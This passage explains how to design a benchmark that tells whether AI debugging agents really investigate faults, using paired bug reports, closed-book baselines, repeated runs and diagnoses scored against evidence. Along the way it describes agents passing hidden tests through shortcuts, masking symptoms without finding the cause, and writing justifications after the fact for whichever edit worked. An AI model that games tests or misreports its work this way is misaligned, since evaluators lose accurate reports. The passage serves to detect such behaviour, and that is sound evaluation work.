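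Comparing the results task by task would give the exact share, but it wouldn't show whether B investigated or guessed in any single run. Agents vary between attempts. If B has an even chance of passing a task with either report, it will pass with the clues and fail without them a quarter of the time, even though the clues make no difference. When B passes with the clues, it may have copied the hint, or it may have ignored the hint and traced the fault.

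The comparison between agents is also subject to chance. Suppose A lost 20 of 100 tasks and gained 10, while B lost 40 and gained 5. The 25-point difference between their drops would have a margin of error of roughly 15 points, so it would be large enough to conclude that B depends more on clues. With 30 tasks at the same rates, the margin would be about 28 points, and the difference could be due to chance.

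### A combined design

The different methods have different blind spots, so a designer can combine them. The table shows what each one contributes.

| Part of the design | Explanation it helps rule out | Explanation that remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Two reports per bug, with and without clues | The agent needed a hint about the cause | The agent remembered the fix |
| Closed-book baseline, using the symptom-only report | The report was enough to name the fault without the code | The code triggered a memory that the report didn't |
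| At least three runs per report | The agent was lucky once | The agent recalls the same fix every time |
| Scored diagnosis with evidence | The agent hid the symptom without finding the cause | The agent guessed the cause and justified it afterward |

Both reports must state the same desired behavior, and the designer must use the same hidden tests for both, including tests that catch shortcuts. Otherwise, the agent might score lower on the symptoms-only report because that report omits a requirement. The agent must also be unable to look up the fix with either report.

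The closed-book baseline should use the same model and ask for the same kind of answer as the scored diagnosis, so the two are comparable. If the model names `period_end` without seeing the code, a correct diagnosis on that task is weaker evidence that the agent investigated.

Luck is a less plausible explanation when an agent finds the fault in repeated runs. Suppose an agent has narrowed the fault to four equally likely places and picks one at random. It will be right a quarter of the time, but it will be right in all three of three independent runs only about 1.6% of the time. The runs must start from identical conditions. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out that the evidence on live test systems can vary between runs, which makes controlled comparison harder. Using saved logs and a fixed copy of the code avoids this problem.

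The agent should submit its diagnosis before it edits the program, though it can first make temporary changes such as printing a value. If it writes the diagnosis at the end, it can describe whichever edit made the symptom disappear. The designer can let the agent revise its diagnosis later but should keep both versions, because a revision that follows a failed check is a sign of investigation. Reviewers should score the diagnosis without knowing whether the repair passed, and confirm that each observation it cites appears in the run's record.

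Asking for a diagnosis may change how the agent works, perhaps by making it more careful. To check, the designer could run part of the set without that request and compare the pass rates. If they differ a lot, results from agents that had to explain themselves may not carry over to ordinary use.

With 100 bugs, two reports per bug and three runs per report, testing each agent takes 600 full runs, plus 300 closed-book answers that take much less compute. Labeling the causes takes more human time, so a designer with a small budget could label only a random sample of the bugs. The sample should include tasks that the agent failed, because an agent may diagnose a bug correctly and still fail to repair it.

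The results are easiest to interpret one task at a time. If an agent repairs a bug in all three symptom-only runs, can't name the fault without the code, and cites evidence it collected during the run, it most likely investigated. If it passes but its diagnosis is wrong, the designer should look for a shortcut that the tests missed. If the diagnosis is right in every run but the repair always fails the same test, the agent may be poor at repair, or the report may lack a requirement.
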